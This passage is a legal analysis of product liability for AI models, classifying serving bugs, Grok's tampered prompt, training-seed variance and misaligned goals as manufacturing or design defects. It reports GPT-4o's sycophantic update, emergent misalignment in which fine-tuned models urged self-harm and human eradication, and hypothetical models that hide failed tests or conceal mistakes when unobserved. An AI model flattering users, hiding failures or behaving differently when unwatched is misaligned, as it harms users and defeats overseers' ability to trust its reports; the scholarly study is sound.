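The other two bugs began on August 25 and affected how the model's tokens were chosen. A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes excluded the most likely token. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the compiler bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

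These faults fit the definition of a manufacturing defect well. Anthropic holds its different kinds of hardware to "strict equivalence standards", which are a specification, and the unaffected requests provide a norm for comparison. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident notice, states that Anthropic never intentionally degrades quality because of demand or other factors. That statement helps the company's reputation, but in a product liability suit it would be an admission on the main point, that the degraded sessions were not what the maker intended.

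Two obstacles remain. First, under the Restatement, the product must have been defective when it was sold or distributed. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 before the bugs appeared, so the definition fits only if the company distributes a new product each time it serves a request. A defendant would reply that this is a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Second, bad answers about code mostly cause people to lose time and money, and Musser (2025) notes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that tort law does not generally make developers pay for such purely economic injuries.

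A later episode looked much the same to users but calls for a different analysis. In spring 2026, people complained for six weeks about the quality of Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company traced the complaints to three changes in the product built around the model, each affecting a different portion of traffic on a different schedule. The model's weights were unaffected. The first change concerned reasoning effort. If a company deliberately lowers that setting, the customers affected receive the product it intended to supply. They can argue that the design is bad, but not that the product departed from its design. Anthropic told Fortune that the faults had "specific technical causes", which could describe either a deliberate setting or an accident.

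An unauthorised change to a prompt is closer to sabotage on the production line. On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 3:15 that morning Pacific time, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. xAI said the change told the model to give a particular response on a political topic, in breach of company policies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its code review.

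If a factory worker fits the wrong bolt against orders, the manufacturer is strictly liable, and a good inspection system is no defence. By the same reasoning, xAI's review process would not have protected it from a claim over an injury that the altered prompt caused. The altered sessions all had the same prompt during those hours, so the right comparison was with the prompt xAI had approved, not with other altered sessions. Outsiders had to take the company's word for what it had approved, though xAI has since published its prompts on GitHub. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI did not say whether the same change explained another reply, in which Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. If the altered prompt produced that reply, it resulted from a departure from what xAI had approved, but an injured person would need another legal theory if it came from training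 or random sampling.

### Bad luck in sampling

Some answers go wrong without any fault, because the software happens to draw a poor token. The compiler bug shows how this differs from a departure from the intended design. Claude's designers use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws from those. Suppose three tokens remain, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the second leads to a harmful answer. Without the bug, the harmful token is drawn 7% of the time. If the bug deletes the most likely token, the other two share all the probability, and the harmful token is drawn 70% of the time.

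A sound session and a faulty one can give a customer the same harmful answer. The sound session drew it by chance from the distribution of outputs the engineers intended, whereas the faulty session drew it from a distribution the bug had altered. The answer alone is weak evidence of which kind of session produced it. If one session in 100 had the bug, and the bug made the harmful answer ten times as likely, a customer who received that answer would have only about a 9 per cent chance of having been in a faulty session, because sound sessions are so much more common.

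If each output counted as the unit, the California definition would make a developer strictly liable for every injurious mistake its model made, however well it had built the model, because any rare bad answer differs from the typical one. An injured person could find some support for this in Barker, where Tobriner described a manufacturing defect as a difference from the maker's "intended result", since no developer intends the harmful answer. The developer may know that some harmful answers will occur, but a bottler also knows that a few bottles in every million will burst, and that knowledge does not make the bad bottles part of the design.

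The difference is that the bottler has a standard for each bottle, a drawing that specifies a wall thickness the weak bottle lacks. A developer that samples at random has usually specified probabilities, and one unlikely token is consistent with them, just as one double six is consistent with fair dice. The customer can still argue that the temperature was too high for the job, or that the software should have checked the answer before acting on it, but those are design claims. The developer's defence weakens when it has set a rule for every answer. If a pharmacy's dosing assistant has a written limit that no reply may exceed, a reply above the limit departs from the specification, even if random sampling produced it. A temperature of zero also sets a rule, because the software should then always choose the most likely token. McAllister reports that in December 2024 Anthropic found and worked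 around a fault that occasionally dropped tokens at that setting. Such a fault could in principle be visible in one output.

### Training runs as production lots

A training run can also be compared with a production lot, like the month of hasps cast from one porous metal. The developer's recipe of architecture, data and schedule is the plan. The random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples, is more like the condition of the furnace on the day of casting. If the same recipe produces a bad trait with one seed but not with others, the trait looks like a departure from the plan.

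*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested this on something close to an alignment trait. The researchers trained a Korean model of 27 billion weights to answer in a certain style, using three different seeds. As a side effect, the model gave more stereotyped answers. The increase ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points across the three runs, a 2.2-fold difference. Testing one trained model twice changed the measure by only 0.013 points, which suggests that the spread came mostly from training. The researchers acknowledge that three runs are too few to show how much a fourth might differ. Stereotyped answers increased in every run, so part of the increase seems to come from the training recipe and the rest from chance. A court that applied the categories strictly would have to treat the first part as a design defect and the second as a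 manufacturing defect.

Variation between training runs can be larger than the differences developers try to measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. The model always chose the most likely token, so random token choice could not add noise. Scores still varied between runs by about twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of the 1,000-question test. The paper's recipe comparisons had assumed that a recipe run twice would give the same score, and some of the reported differences were smaller than this variation. A plaintiff who blames a bad trait on one change to the recipe has the same difficulty separating the effect of that change from variation between runs.

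Other evidence suggests that training runs are more stable. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on grammar tests in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. On a learning scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.020 and an average of 0.061, though it was 0.160 or more in a tenth of the combinations. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models with different seeds differed in the probabilities they gave the next token. The models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, except for the smaller ones, which never did. Larger models converged again faster. Very large models may therefore vary less between seeds, at least in ordinary text prediction. It is unknown whether this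 also holds for rare or unwanted traits, and few developers could afford to repeat a full-size run to find out.

That expense also creates a legal problem, because a developer normally sells the product of one run. The plaintiff has no other runs to compare it with, and a model retrained for the lawsuit could hardly count as a typical unit of a product line, since the developer never sold any such models. The average of many runs may not show what the developer intended, either. A company that trains five small models and releases the best one intended to sell an unusually good model. If the standard is the model that passed the company's release tests, the product can never depart from it, since the two are the same file. The only remaining standard is a written specification, which has all the weaknesses that Turner and Richardson found in specifications for code.

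Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, identifies a similar problem in legal procedure. Tschider argues that design and manufacture converge into one process because developers keep tuning a model until release. Depending on how they describe that process, one court might hold a developer strictly liable for a flaw while another refuses to hear a manufacturing claim about a comparable one. A model that keeps learning from its users is even harder to classify, because neither design nor manufacture ever ends, and treating it as complete on the date of sale is a legal fiction.

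The comparison becomes easier when many businesses fine-tune the same base model. If 1,000 firms start from identical weights and follow one supplier's recipe with similar data, and one tuned model starts to insult customers, the other 999 provide a norm to compare it with. But Tschider points out that it may be hard to tell whether the fault came from the original developer or the later adaptation, so the injured person could prove that the model departed from the norm and still not know whom to sue.

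### Software bugs in court

Courts have dealt with ordinary software bugs more often than faulty training runs, but they disagree about whether product liability law covers software. Alexander (2021) describes a Michigan federal decision over a death on a robotic assembly line as probably the first to treat software as a product under a state's product liability law. Lubin's *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* surveys all 50 states and finds widespread inconsistency, with some states limiting "product" to tangible things. The question matters less for software inside a car, because the car is a product whether or not its code is.

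The Camry case before Judge Selna is the most detailed example. In April 2009 Ida Starr St. John stopped at a stop sign outside a school. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake the car "just went wild" and sped up while she tried to stop it. It hit a tree and then a brick column at the school gymnasium. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. The plaintiff's experts said the code was complex and that bugs in it could corrupt the memory and halt a task that set the throttle, monitored for failures and started the car's emergency responses. They could not identify the bug that was triggered that day, and the software kept no record of its own failures.

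The suit alleged both manufacturing and design defects, but the plaintiff had stopped pursuing the manufacturing claim by the time of the ruling. Selna therefore gave Toyota judgment on that claim and let the design claim go to a jury, without having to decide which kind of defect a bug was. Under the opinion's definitions, a bug could be a design defect because every Camry of that type ran the same code, or a manufacturing defect because nobody at Toyota intended a throttle task to stop running.

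Because the plaintiff claimed a design defect, the case fell under Georgia's risk-utility test, which considers safer alternatives. The test did not require anyone to write corrected code. The experts proposed a brake override that would compare the brake pedal with the actual throttle angle, and brakes that would keep their power assistance when the throttle stuck open. Selna held that a jury could find either alternative feasible. A plaintiff can thus propose a safeguard against a bug's effects instead of a fix for the bug, at least when the danger is as obvious as a runaway car.

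In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury found against Toyota over a 2007 Camry crash that injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013) credits much of the case to Michael Barr, a software expert who had studied the throttle code. Toyota had won three earlier jury trials, but none of those plaintiffs had alleged the software defect Barr described. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that the expert testimony covered bit flips as well as halted tasks that would disable the fail-safes.

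The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* gave jurors one box to tick for "manufacturers' products liability" and did not ask about the kind of defect, so the verdict does not settle how to classify a bug. The jurors ticked the box, found that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of others, and rejected a separate claim of deceit. Toyota settled before they could decide on punitive damages. The case is good evidence that a jury will hold a manufacturer liable for a bug shared by a whole model of car, but it does not show which rule the jurors thought they were applying.

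Other plaintiffs have avoided the defect categories by relying on a promise or on property rights. Buyers of Ford cars sued over MyFord Touch, a dashboard system they said Ford had never fixed. According to a 2018 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Ford replied that its software updates had improved the system. The opinion also examines the limited warranty that came with the cars. A warranty can supply a standard for judging a product even when every unit has the same fault. The law firm Seyfarth describes a suit over a faulty software update that Porsche sent to a customer's car, in which the judge let the owner proceed with a claim for trespass to personal property. Porsche argued that anyone who buys a car with a satellite antenna agrees to receive transmissions, but the judge declined to decide at that stage whether that consent covered updates.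 The owner's theory might suit an AI customer whose supplier replaces a working model overnight, provided the model runs on equipment the customer owns.

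## Whether a misaligned goal in every copy is a manufacturing or a design defect

The Camry plaintiff gave up the manufacturing claim, but someone injured by a misaligned goal that every copy of a model shares would have good reason to bring one, because it would avoid any argument about the developer's care or the model's benefits.

A California court would start from the Barker opinion, in which Tobriner wrote that a product with a manufacturing defect "differs from the manufacturer's intended result or from other ostensibly identical units". A model that tries to make unfinished work look finished, when its developer meant it to be candid, meets the first half of this definition but not the second, because every copy has the same goal.

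The word "or" implies that a product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from either the maker's intention or the other units. But Tobriner's example, the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes, differs from both. With a design defect, Tobriner wrote, "the plans and all such units will reflect the same design". Copies of a misaligned model match one another but differ from their developer's stated plans.

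### Gloves and pills

Later California cases have involved products of this kind. Christine McGinnis, a respiratory technician, used thousands of pairs of Baxter's latex gloves and developed a life-threatening allergy to proteins left on the rubber. Baxter had begun studying the problem around 1988 and worked out target protein levels. Her lawyer told the jury that the company had meant to make a low-protein glove but "didn't execute their intent." The jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded her $886,921. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Court of Appeal agreed in *In Re Coordinated Latex Glove Litigation* (Huffman, 2002).

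The court held that Baxter's protein targets were goals and that McGinnis had not shown they were enforceable standards. Baxter had processed the gloves as it intended at the time, given what it knew. Huffman read both halves of Barker's definition as assuming a suitable design from which production then departs. Treating a company's research goals as its design would "essentially penalize the manufacturer for doing documented research".

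An AI developer would compare its published rules with Baxter's targets, and OpenAI already describes its Model Spec as partly a training target. The comparison is imperfect. Baxter knowingly sold gloves with a wide range of protein levels and was still working out its targets while the gloves were on sale. A developer that publishes a rule against deceiving users before it releases a model has already decided that the model should not deceive them. Huffman also relied on the extra protection that California gives makers of important medical products, which the maker of a general chatbot could not easily claim.

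In September 2025, a California trial court was more generous to plaintiffs and let users of the heartburn drug ranitidine try a "hybrid" theory of defect. They claimed that the pills contained too much NDMA, a suspected carcinogen. Federal law barred their design claims, and they conceded that they could not prove an ordinary manufacturing defect. The court reasoned that no manufacturer intends its pills to contain excessive levels of a carcinogen, so a process that put such levels in every pill could itself be defective. A misaligned goal fits this theory almost exactly, because the developer does not intend it but the training process puts it in every copy.

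The ranitidine plaintiffs still had to find the evidence, and Alexander, who writes from the defence side, expects them to fail. He argues that a company's intentions for a drug, such as treating a disease without excessive risk, are not part of the drug's design, which consists of the active ingredient and whatever else goes into the pill.

Bexis (2025), on the same defence-side blog, lists more than twenty federal decisions since 2013 that enforce the distinction between the two claims, mostly by dismissing a manufacturing claim about a whole product line. In one 2014 decision, the plaintiff argued that the company had not intended the injuries its device caused her. The court agreed, but held that "intended result" in Barker means the result of the manufacturing process, not the injury.

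Nearly all of these cases concern prescription drugs, vaccines and medical devices, for which California does not allow strict liability for design. The plaintiffs therefore had a strong motive to relabel their design claims as manufacturing claims, and the judges had reason to be suspicious. Someone suing an AI developer could bring both claims openly. But a developer that cited these decisions would probably win on this issue in most California courtrooms today.

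The 2014 ruling leaves room for a narrower argument. If a model has a manufacturing process, it is training, which produces the weights. A plaintiff could concede that the injury itself proves nothing and argue instead that training gave the weights a disposition the developer had tried to prevent. The strength of that argument depends on how the disposition arose.

### Three ways a shared goal goes wrong

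Sometimes the developer wants the bad goal. A company might train a companion chatbot to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible. If it succeeds, the chatbot matches both the company's intention and every other copy, as Barker's loader matched its plans, so an injured person has only a design claim. Oddly, the company that meant to exploit its customers gets the more lenient rule, while one that tried to build an honest model and failed might face strict liability. Product law already does this with physical products, applying a balancing test to a maker that deliberately leaves off a guard and strict liability to one whose welder makes a mistake.

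More often the developer's goal is sound and something goes wrong between the intention and the weights. The training signal may reward something other than what the developer wanted, or the model may learn something other than what the signal rewards. Hägele and colleagues divide bias, the consistent part of a model's error, along these lines. Let g be the behaviour the developer intends, r the behaviour that the training signal rewards most, and m the model's average behaviour. Then

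m − g = (r − g) + (m − r).

The term r − g is the specification part of the bias, and m − r is the learned part. Suppose a developer wants its model to praise 20 business plans in every 100, because that is how many deserve it. The reward is highest for a model that praises 50, and the trained model praises 60. The bias is 40 plans, of which 30 come from the reward and 10 from imperfect learning.

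The two parts can also offset each other. If the trained model praised only 25 plans, its bias would be 5, because a learning error of −25 would cancel most of the reward's error of 30. More training would then make the model worse by moving it from 25 toward 50. Hägele and colleagues worry that the specification part will come to dominate, because they expect both the learned part and random variation to shrink toward zero as models become more capable, and better learning cannot correct a wrong reward. They did not measure the two parts separately, and they believed that their test tasks had no meaningful specification error. Their division is a definition, and they have no data on how large each part usually is.

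It suggests a simple legal rule. A model that faithfully learns a bad reward would have a design defect, because people chose the reward, much like a part made to a drawing with the wrong dimension. A model that fails to learn a good reward would have a manufacturing defect, like a part that doesn't match a correct drawing. Two episodes from 2025 show how well this rule works.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

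On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) was that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

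A small change in weighting can reverse what training favours. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the frank answer's reward is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering answer's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The frank answer gets the higher reward when w is below 0.375. Above that, training pushes the model toward flattery, and every copy inherits the tendency.

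A plaintiff would have strong evidence that OpenAI did not intend the sycophancy. The company wrote that the model reinforced negative emotions "in ways that were not intended" and that the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it starts from the Model Spec's principles when shaping the model's behaviour.

The case for a design defect is better. OpenAI chose the reward signals and their weights, which it acknowledges shape the model's behaviour. The update was meant to improve the model's default personality, which the company wanted to be supportive. Flattery is an excess of that quality, and a jury can decide how much is too much only by weighing competing considerations. OpenAI weighed them itself before the launch. Its standard tests and a small user trial looked good, but some expert testers thought the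 model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. The company launched anyway and later said this was the wrong call.

An injured user would still have a remedy if the misaligned goal were classified as a design defect. The previous version of GPT-4o was a safer alternative, and OpenAI restored it in about 24 hours.

### Emergent misalignment

The second episode began with a 2025 laboratory experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on computer code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

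According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had selected for showing interesting behaviour, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the researchers presented the insecure code as educational. The model may therefore have learned something about the apparent intent behind the code, though researchers still disagree about the cause.

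Suppose a software company fine-tunes a model on its own old code, unaware that the code is full of security holes. The resulting model is a good coding assistant but sometimes recommends violence to people who ask about money. No reward favoured that advice, so the fault seems to belong to the learned part of the bias, and the simple rule would classify it as a manufacturing defect.

The training signal covered only code, so it favoured no answer to a question about money, and r in the formula is undefined. One expert could testify that the model learned the wrong lesson, another that the company's training signal failed to cover ordinary conversation, and both would be describing the same facts. The division into specification and learned parts works when training scores the behaviour in dispute, but many dangerous dispositions appear in situations that training never scored.

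Repeated training runs give firmer evidence. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models of different sizes on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned from insecure code with both seeds. Three others became more misaligned with one seed but not the other. The misalignment looks like a design defect in the first two models, and like a manufacturing defect affecting a whole production lot in the other three.

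The effect was more reliable in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three data sets, and none of the pretraining methods consistently prevented it. The results may differ because of the training data or how each team measured misalignment. Domingues and colleagues warn that reported rates change with the questions, the model that grades the answers, and the cut-off scores.

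Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked when the misalignment appeared, and found that the models had learned most of the coding task first. Stopping early would have avoided misalignment entirely in five of the seven runs where it appeared, while keeping at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the last safe point was step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93 per cent of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. Someone chooses how long to train, which favours the design label.

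Whether the defect is classed as manufacturing or design would matter to a developer that says it could not have foreseen the misaligned goal. Under the Restatement, a design defect requires a foreseeable risk, but a manufacturing defect does not. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports that leading language models are not naturally good at predicting from training data alone whether a model will turn out misaligned, though a forecasting method that breaks the problem down does significantly better than chance. A developer could therefore argue that nobody could have predicted the goal from its training data. It would have a harder time arguing that it did not know about the general risk, since researchers have published on it repeatedly since 2025.

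### What counts as the plan

A factory that makes a part such as Cronin's hasp has a drawing of the finished part and instructions for making it. A batch of porous hasps departs from the drawing even if the workers followed instructions that called for the wrong furnace temperature.

A model's training recipe looks more like furnace instructions than a drawing, because it does not describe the finished product. If a document such as the Model Spec or Claude's constitution counts as the drawing, a badly chosen reward is a fault in the process, and both episodes from 2025 could involve manufacturing defects. If no such document counts, the recipe is the only plan, and any defect that follows from it is a design defect. The classification depends more on whether such a document counts as the drawing than on whether the reward or the learning went wrong.

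The argument for counting the document as a specification begins with the wording of the law. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction refers to the maker's "design or specifications", and a published rule about behaviour is a specification in the ordinary sense of the word. Developers also measure compliance with such rules, as a factory inspects parts against a drawing.

The Restatement drafters' reasons for strict liability apply to a hidden goal as well as to a flawed bottle. A goal of deceiving customers also gives them no benefit to weigh against the harm. Turner and Richardson relied on similar features when they called a coding slip in every copy a manufacturing defect. Molinari (2024), in *Algorithmic Harm and Design Defects*, also sees a problem with applying design-defect standards to machine-learning products.

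The developer would answer that it chose the data, the rewards and the moment of release, and that such choices are ordinarily called design. The finished weights are the blueprint, and every copy matches them exactly. Documents about good behaviour state aims, as Baxter's protein targets did. No company intends its product to hurt people, so if general aims counted as design, a plaintiff could relabel any design defect as a manufacturing defect, and makers would become insurers of everyone who used their products. Huffman stressed that strict liability never went that far. Henderson's phrase "inadvertent design defect" also supports calling the misaligned goal a design defect.

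The argument that the weights are the blueprint would classify some manufacturing errors as design defects. Suppose an engineer loads a reward file with a plus sign where the recipe has a minus, so that training rewards deception and every copy learns to deceive. On the developer's theory this is a design defect, because the copies match the released weights. But the company departed from its own recipe by mistake, as a factory does when it pours the wrong alloy. A court should be able to call that a manufacturing defect without consulting any document about values.

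When the training run followed the planned recipe, the classification should depend on how definite the written rule was. An inspector could check "Tell the user when a test has failed" against the model's reports. A model that learned to hide failed tests breaks that rule, and the developer can hardly argue that hiding them was part of the design. "Be honest and helpful" is much less definite, because honesty and helpfulness sometimes conflict and somebody has to decide how much of each is right.

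A plaintiff would have to name the rule the model broke, which an overall misalignment score does not show. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 training data sets and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, dangerous content and discrimination. They found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

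On this view the sycophancy update remains a design defect, and a model that hides failed tests in violation of a published rule has a manufacturing defect. California judges have not adopted this view, and Huffman's opinion is a serious obstacle to it. Legislators have noticed that developers may try to argue in their defence that a system acted contrary to its design, and some bills would bar that defence.

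### Geistfeld's perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, sees a danger in letting written aims define the product. He is the reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so his argument may influence the rules the Institute proposes. He makes it in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (July 2026), and the abstract is on the Institute's blog, The ALI Adviser.

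In Geistfeld's reading of the Restatement (Third), whether a product has a manufacturing defect depends on the maker's "manifest intent". An airbag maker manifestly intends the bag to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If the bag inflates as specified and the passenger is hurt anyway, the bag has still worked as the maker intended.

Developers typically write AI safety measures as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". The intended result is then safety itself, so the developer is strictly liable for every crash and every harmful reply that gets through, however carefully it built the system. A developer that adds a safety measure therefore takes on liability for each time the measure fails, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

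The size of the tax depends on what happens to a developer that leaves the measure out. Suppose a chatbot with no filter would cause harm worth H dollars, and injured people would win their design claims with probability q. The developer expects to pay qH. A filter that prevents a share e of the harm leaves (1 − e)H, and under strict liability the developer pays all of it. Even if the filter costs nothing to build, adding it raises the developer's bill whenever

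1 − e > q.

A filter that stops 99 per cent of the harm therefore saves the developer money unless design claims succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, while one that stops 30 per cent saves money only if they succeed more than 70 per cent of the time. The tax is largest for partial safety measures, and it grows as design claims become harder to win.

These claims may be very hard to win. The abstract of another article by Geistfeld, on insurance and AI, reprinted on LexBlog, reports that many tort scholars expect negligence or a defect to be infeasible to prove in most AI cases because the systems' decisions are so opaque. If they are right, q is close to zero, and even an excellent filter would raise its developer's costs. Those scholars favour strict liability for companies that distribute AI commercially, with no need to prove a defect. A developer without a filter would then pay for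 all the harm, q would equal 1, and the perfection tax would disappear. Geistfeld objects that the theory behind this proposal biases the analysis in favour of strict liability.

Courts could also avoid the tax by following the glove decision. An airbag maker hopes to protect passengers, and nobody treats that hope as the airbag's design. A judge could treat "do not crash" the same way. But the airbag maker also has a list of triggers that the court can use as the standard, while a learned disposition has only weights, whose values nobody specified. If aims never count as part of the design, hardly any learned failure can be a manufacturing defect, and a developer that deliberately describes its aims in general terms fares as well as one with nothing to hide.

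Geistfeld's own remedy goes back to section 402A of the 1965 Restatement. Building on Michael Green's research into the section's origins, Geistfeld argues that it rested on a kind of warranty imposed by tort law. On this account, a defect is a malfunction that frustrates consumers' expectations, whether or not the product matches a blueprint. The malfunction is itself the defect, whereas the malfunction doctrine treats a failure as possible evidence of one. A safety measure would be defective if it performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers whom the maker has adequately warned about inherent dangers do not expect to avoid every risk, so one crash or one harmful reply would not prove a malfunction.

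The remedy removes much of the difficulty with a misaligned goal in every copy, because the jury would not need to find the developer's plan or compare copies. A customer who has read that an assistant makes mistakes still does not expect it to hide them in pursuit of its own goal. Deliberate concealment would therefore probably count as a malfunction, while random errors within the range the customer was warned about would not.

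An old objection to the consumer expectations test is that a warning can lower expectations without making the product safer. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, describes the complaint that the test does little for safety when a danger is obvious. An AI developer could lower expectations by printing on every screen that its assistant may pursue goals the user did not give it.

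California's high court rejected this kind of escape from liability in 1972. Tobriner recalled that the Cronin court had refused to let the public's low opinion of a dangerous product reduce its maker's responsibility. On the same day it decided Cronin, the court also held that a jury could find a power lawnmower defective because of an unguarded hole that anyone could see.

Geistfeld's remedy gives some protection because it covers only warnings about inherent dangers. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that emergent misalignment is often not inherent, since a shorter training run would have avoided it. But to decide whether a danger is inherent, a jury has to decide whether a safer model was feasible, which is the question in a design case. Most courts already fold the weighing of risks and benefits into the consumer expectations test, according to NYU Law's *Product Liability Law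 in the Age of AI*, a description of a casebook.

Consumers may also have no settled expectations of a new technology. Tobriner quoted the legal scholar Wade's remark that a consumer often "would have no idea how safe the product could be made". Before McGinnis's appeal, the Court of Appeal had refused to apply the consumer expectations test to latex gloves, because judging an allergic reaction depends on medicine and on the science of making gloves. A judge may likewise doubt that ordinary people can say how safe a language model should be.

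A standard that depends on what the buyer knew would also need a separate way to account for bystanders, because a pedestrian hit by an automated truck has never read the warning in the owner's manual. Barker's rules protect bystanders as well as users.

### Would developers write vaguer rules?

If departing from a published rule brought strict liability, a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to publish fewer or vaguer rules. "Report every failed test" might become "aim to be transparent about your work". Arthur Reyes predicted this for ordinary software, and Huffman has a similar worry about penalising documented research. The public would lose out, because detailed rules let outsiders check what a company has promised.

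Developers have reasons to resist the advice. They use these documents to train and test their models, and a vague rule is hard to grade against. They could keep a detailed version private, but plaintiffs would obtain it in a lawsuit. McGinnis's lawyers put Baxter's internal memoranda and test data before the jury. To avoid this, a company would have to stop writing precise rules even for its own engineers, and its models would probably get worse. Companies would more likely make cosmetic changes. They would keep the detail and add more statements that the document is only a goal, and they would be vaguest about the subjects on which people are most likely to get hurt.

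Lawmakers could instead let detailed standards protect developers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* considers a compromise in which companies or a standards body would publish best practices for managing risk, and a company that met them would be safe from most suits. The essay warns that legal definitions of this kind tend to erode over time. A company that wrote its own standard would also be tempted to set it low.

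Developers could also write rules with tolerances, as bottlers do. A pharmacy assistant's specification might require that at least 98 per cent of its replies about medicines include the correct dose limit. A single reply without the limit would then not depart from the specification. But if the model failed on 40 replies out of 1,000, an expert could testify that a model that just met the specification would fail on about 20, give or take 4 or 5, so 40 is strong evidence of a departure. This would remove most of the perfection tax, because the developer would be strictly liable only for missing the rate it had set. But the developer would be publicly admitting that up to 2 per cent of replies may leave out the limit, and plaintiffs would quote that in their design claims.

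Tolerances suit random errors better than misaligned goals. A model that conceals its mistakes only when it believes nobody will check could meet a 98 per cent standard on every test its developer runs. For the standard to cover this behaviour, the developer would have to specify what the model must never try to do, with no tolerance for exceptions.

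## Proving a defect without naming its kind

An injured person may still have a case without showing what the developer specified or which kind of defect a misaligned goal is. American courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself. Courts in the European Union apply one test of safety to every kind of defect.

### The malfunction doctrine

Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) contains the American rule, known as the malfunction doctrine. The plaintiff doesn't have to identify a specific defect but must show that the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and that it did not result solely from something else, such as misuse, wear or a careless repair. The jury may then infer that the product was defective when the maker sold it, or it may accept the maker's explanation.

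The drafters give the example of a man who has used a new blender about ten times, only for milkshakes, when the glass shatters and a piece hits his eye. He doesn't need an expert on glass to show that the blender was defective. If he had dropped a spoon into it, the spoon would explain the accident, and a defect could no longer be inferred.

The jury usually infers a manufacturing defect, but the drafters also imagined an aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight because of a design error. In theory the victims could study the drawings and prove that a safer design existed. The drafters saw no reason to make them pay for that work, so the jury may infer a defect without deciding which kind it was.

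In a typical case, a fire has destroyed much of the evidence. Sandra Speller died in a New York house fire that began in the kitchen, and her family blamed the refrigerator's wiring but could not identify a fault in it. The defendants relied on a fire marshal's conclusion that the fire had started on the stove. The family's experts testified that it had started in the upper right part of the refrigerator, where much of the wiring ran. In 2003 New York's highest court sent the case to a jury because the experts' testimony, if the jurors believed it, ruled out the stove as the source.

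A plaintiff who relies on the doctrine must overcome rival explanations, such as Toyota's claim in the Camry case that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

The malfunction doctrine comes from a rule of negligence law called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the 1863 English case that made the rule famous, a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's upper window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what the merchant's workers had done wrong, but barrels seldom fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. The waitress in the 1944 Coca-Cola case won by the same rule. The malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect instead of carelessness, so the maker's care doesn't matter.

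If a court accepts that an AI model is a product, a long record of working well becomes a much weaker defence than it is for physical products. In 2009 Pennsylvania's highest court rejected a claim over a spark detector in a particleboard factory. The detector had worked for ten years before it failed, which made it hard to infer that it was defective when sold. A model's weights do not wear out, so a model that behaves well for a year and then hides a failed test probably had that disposition from the start and only later met the trigger. The developer's best rival explanation is the prompt, since a user who spends an hour coaxing a model past its rules has, in effect, misused the product.

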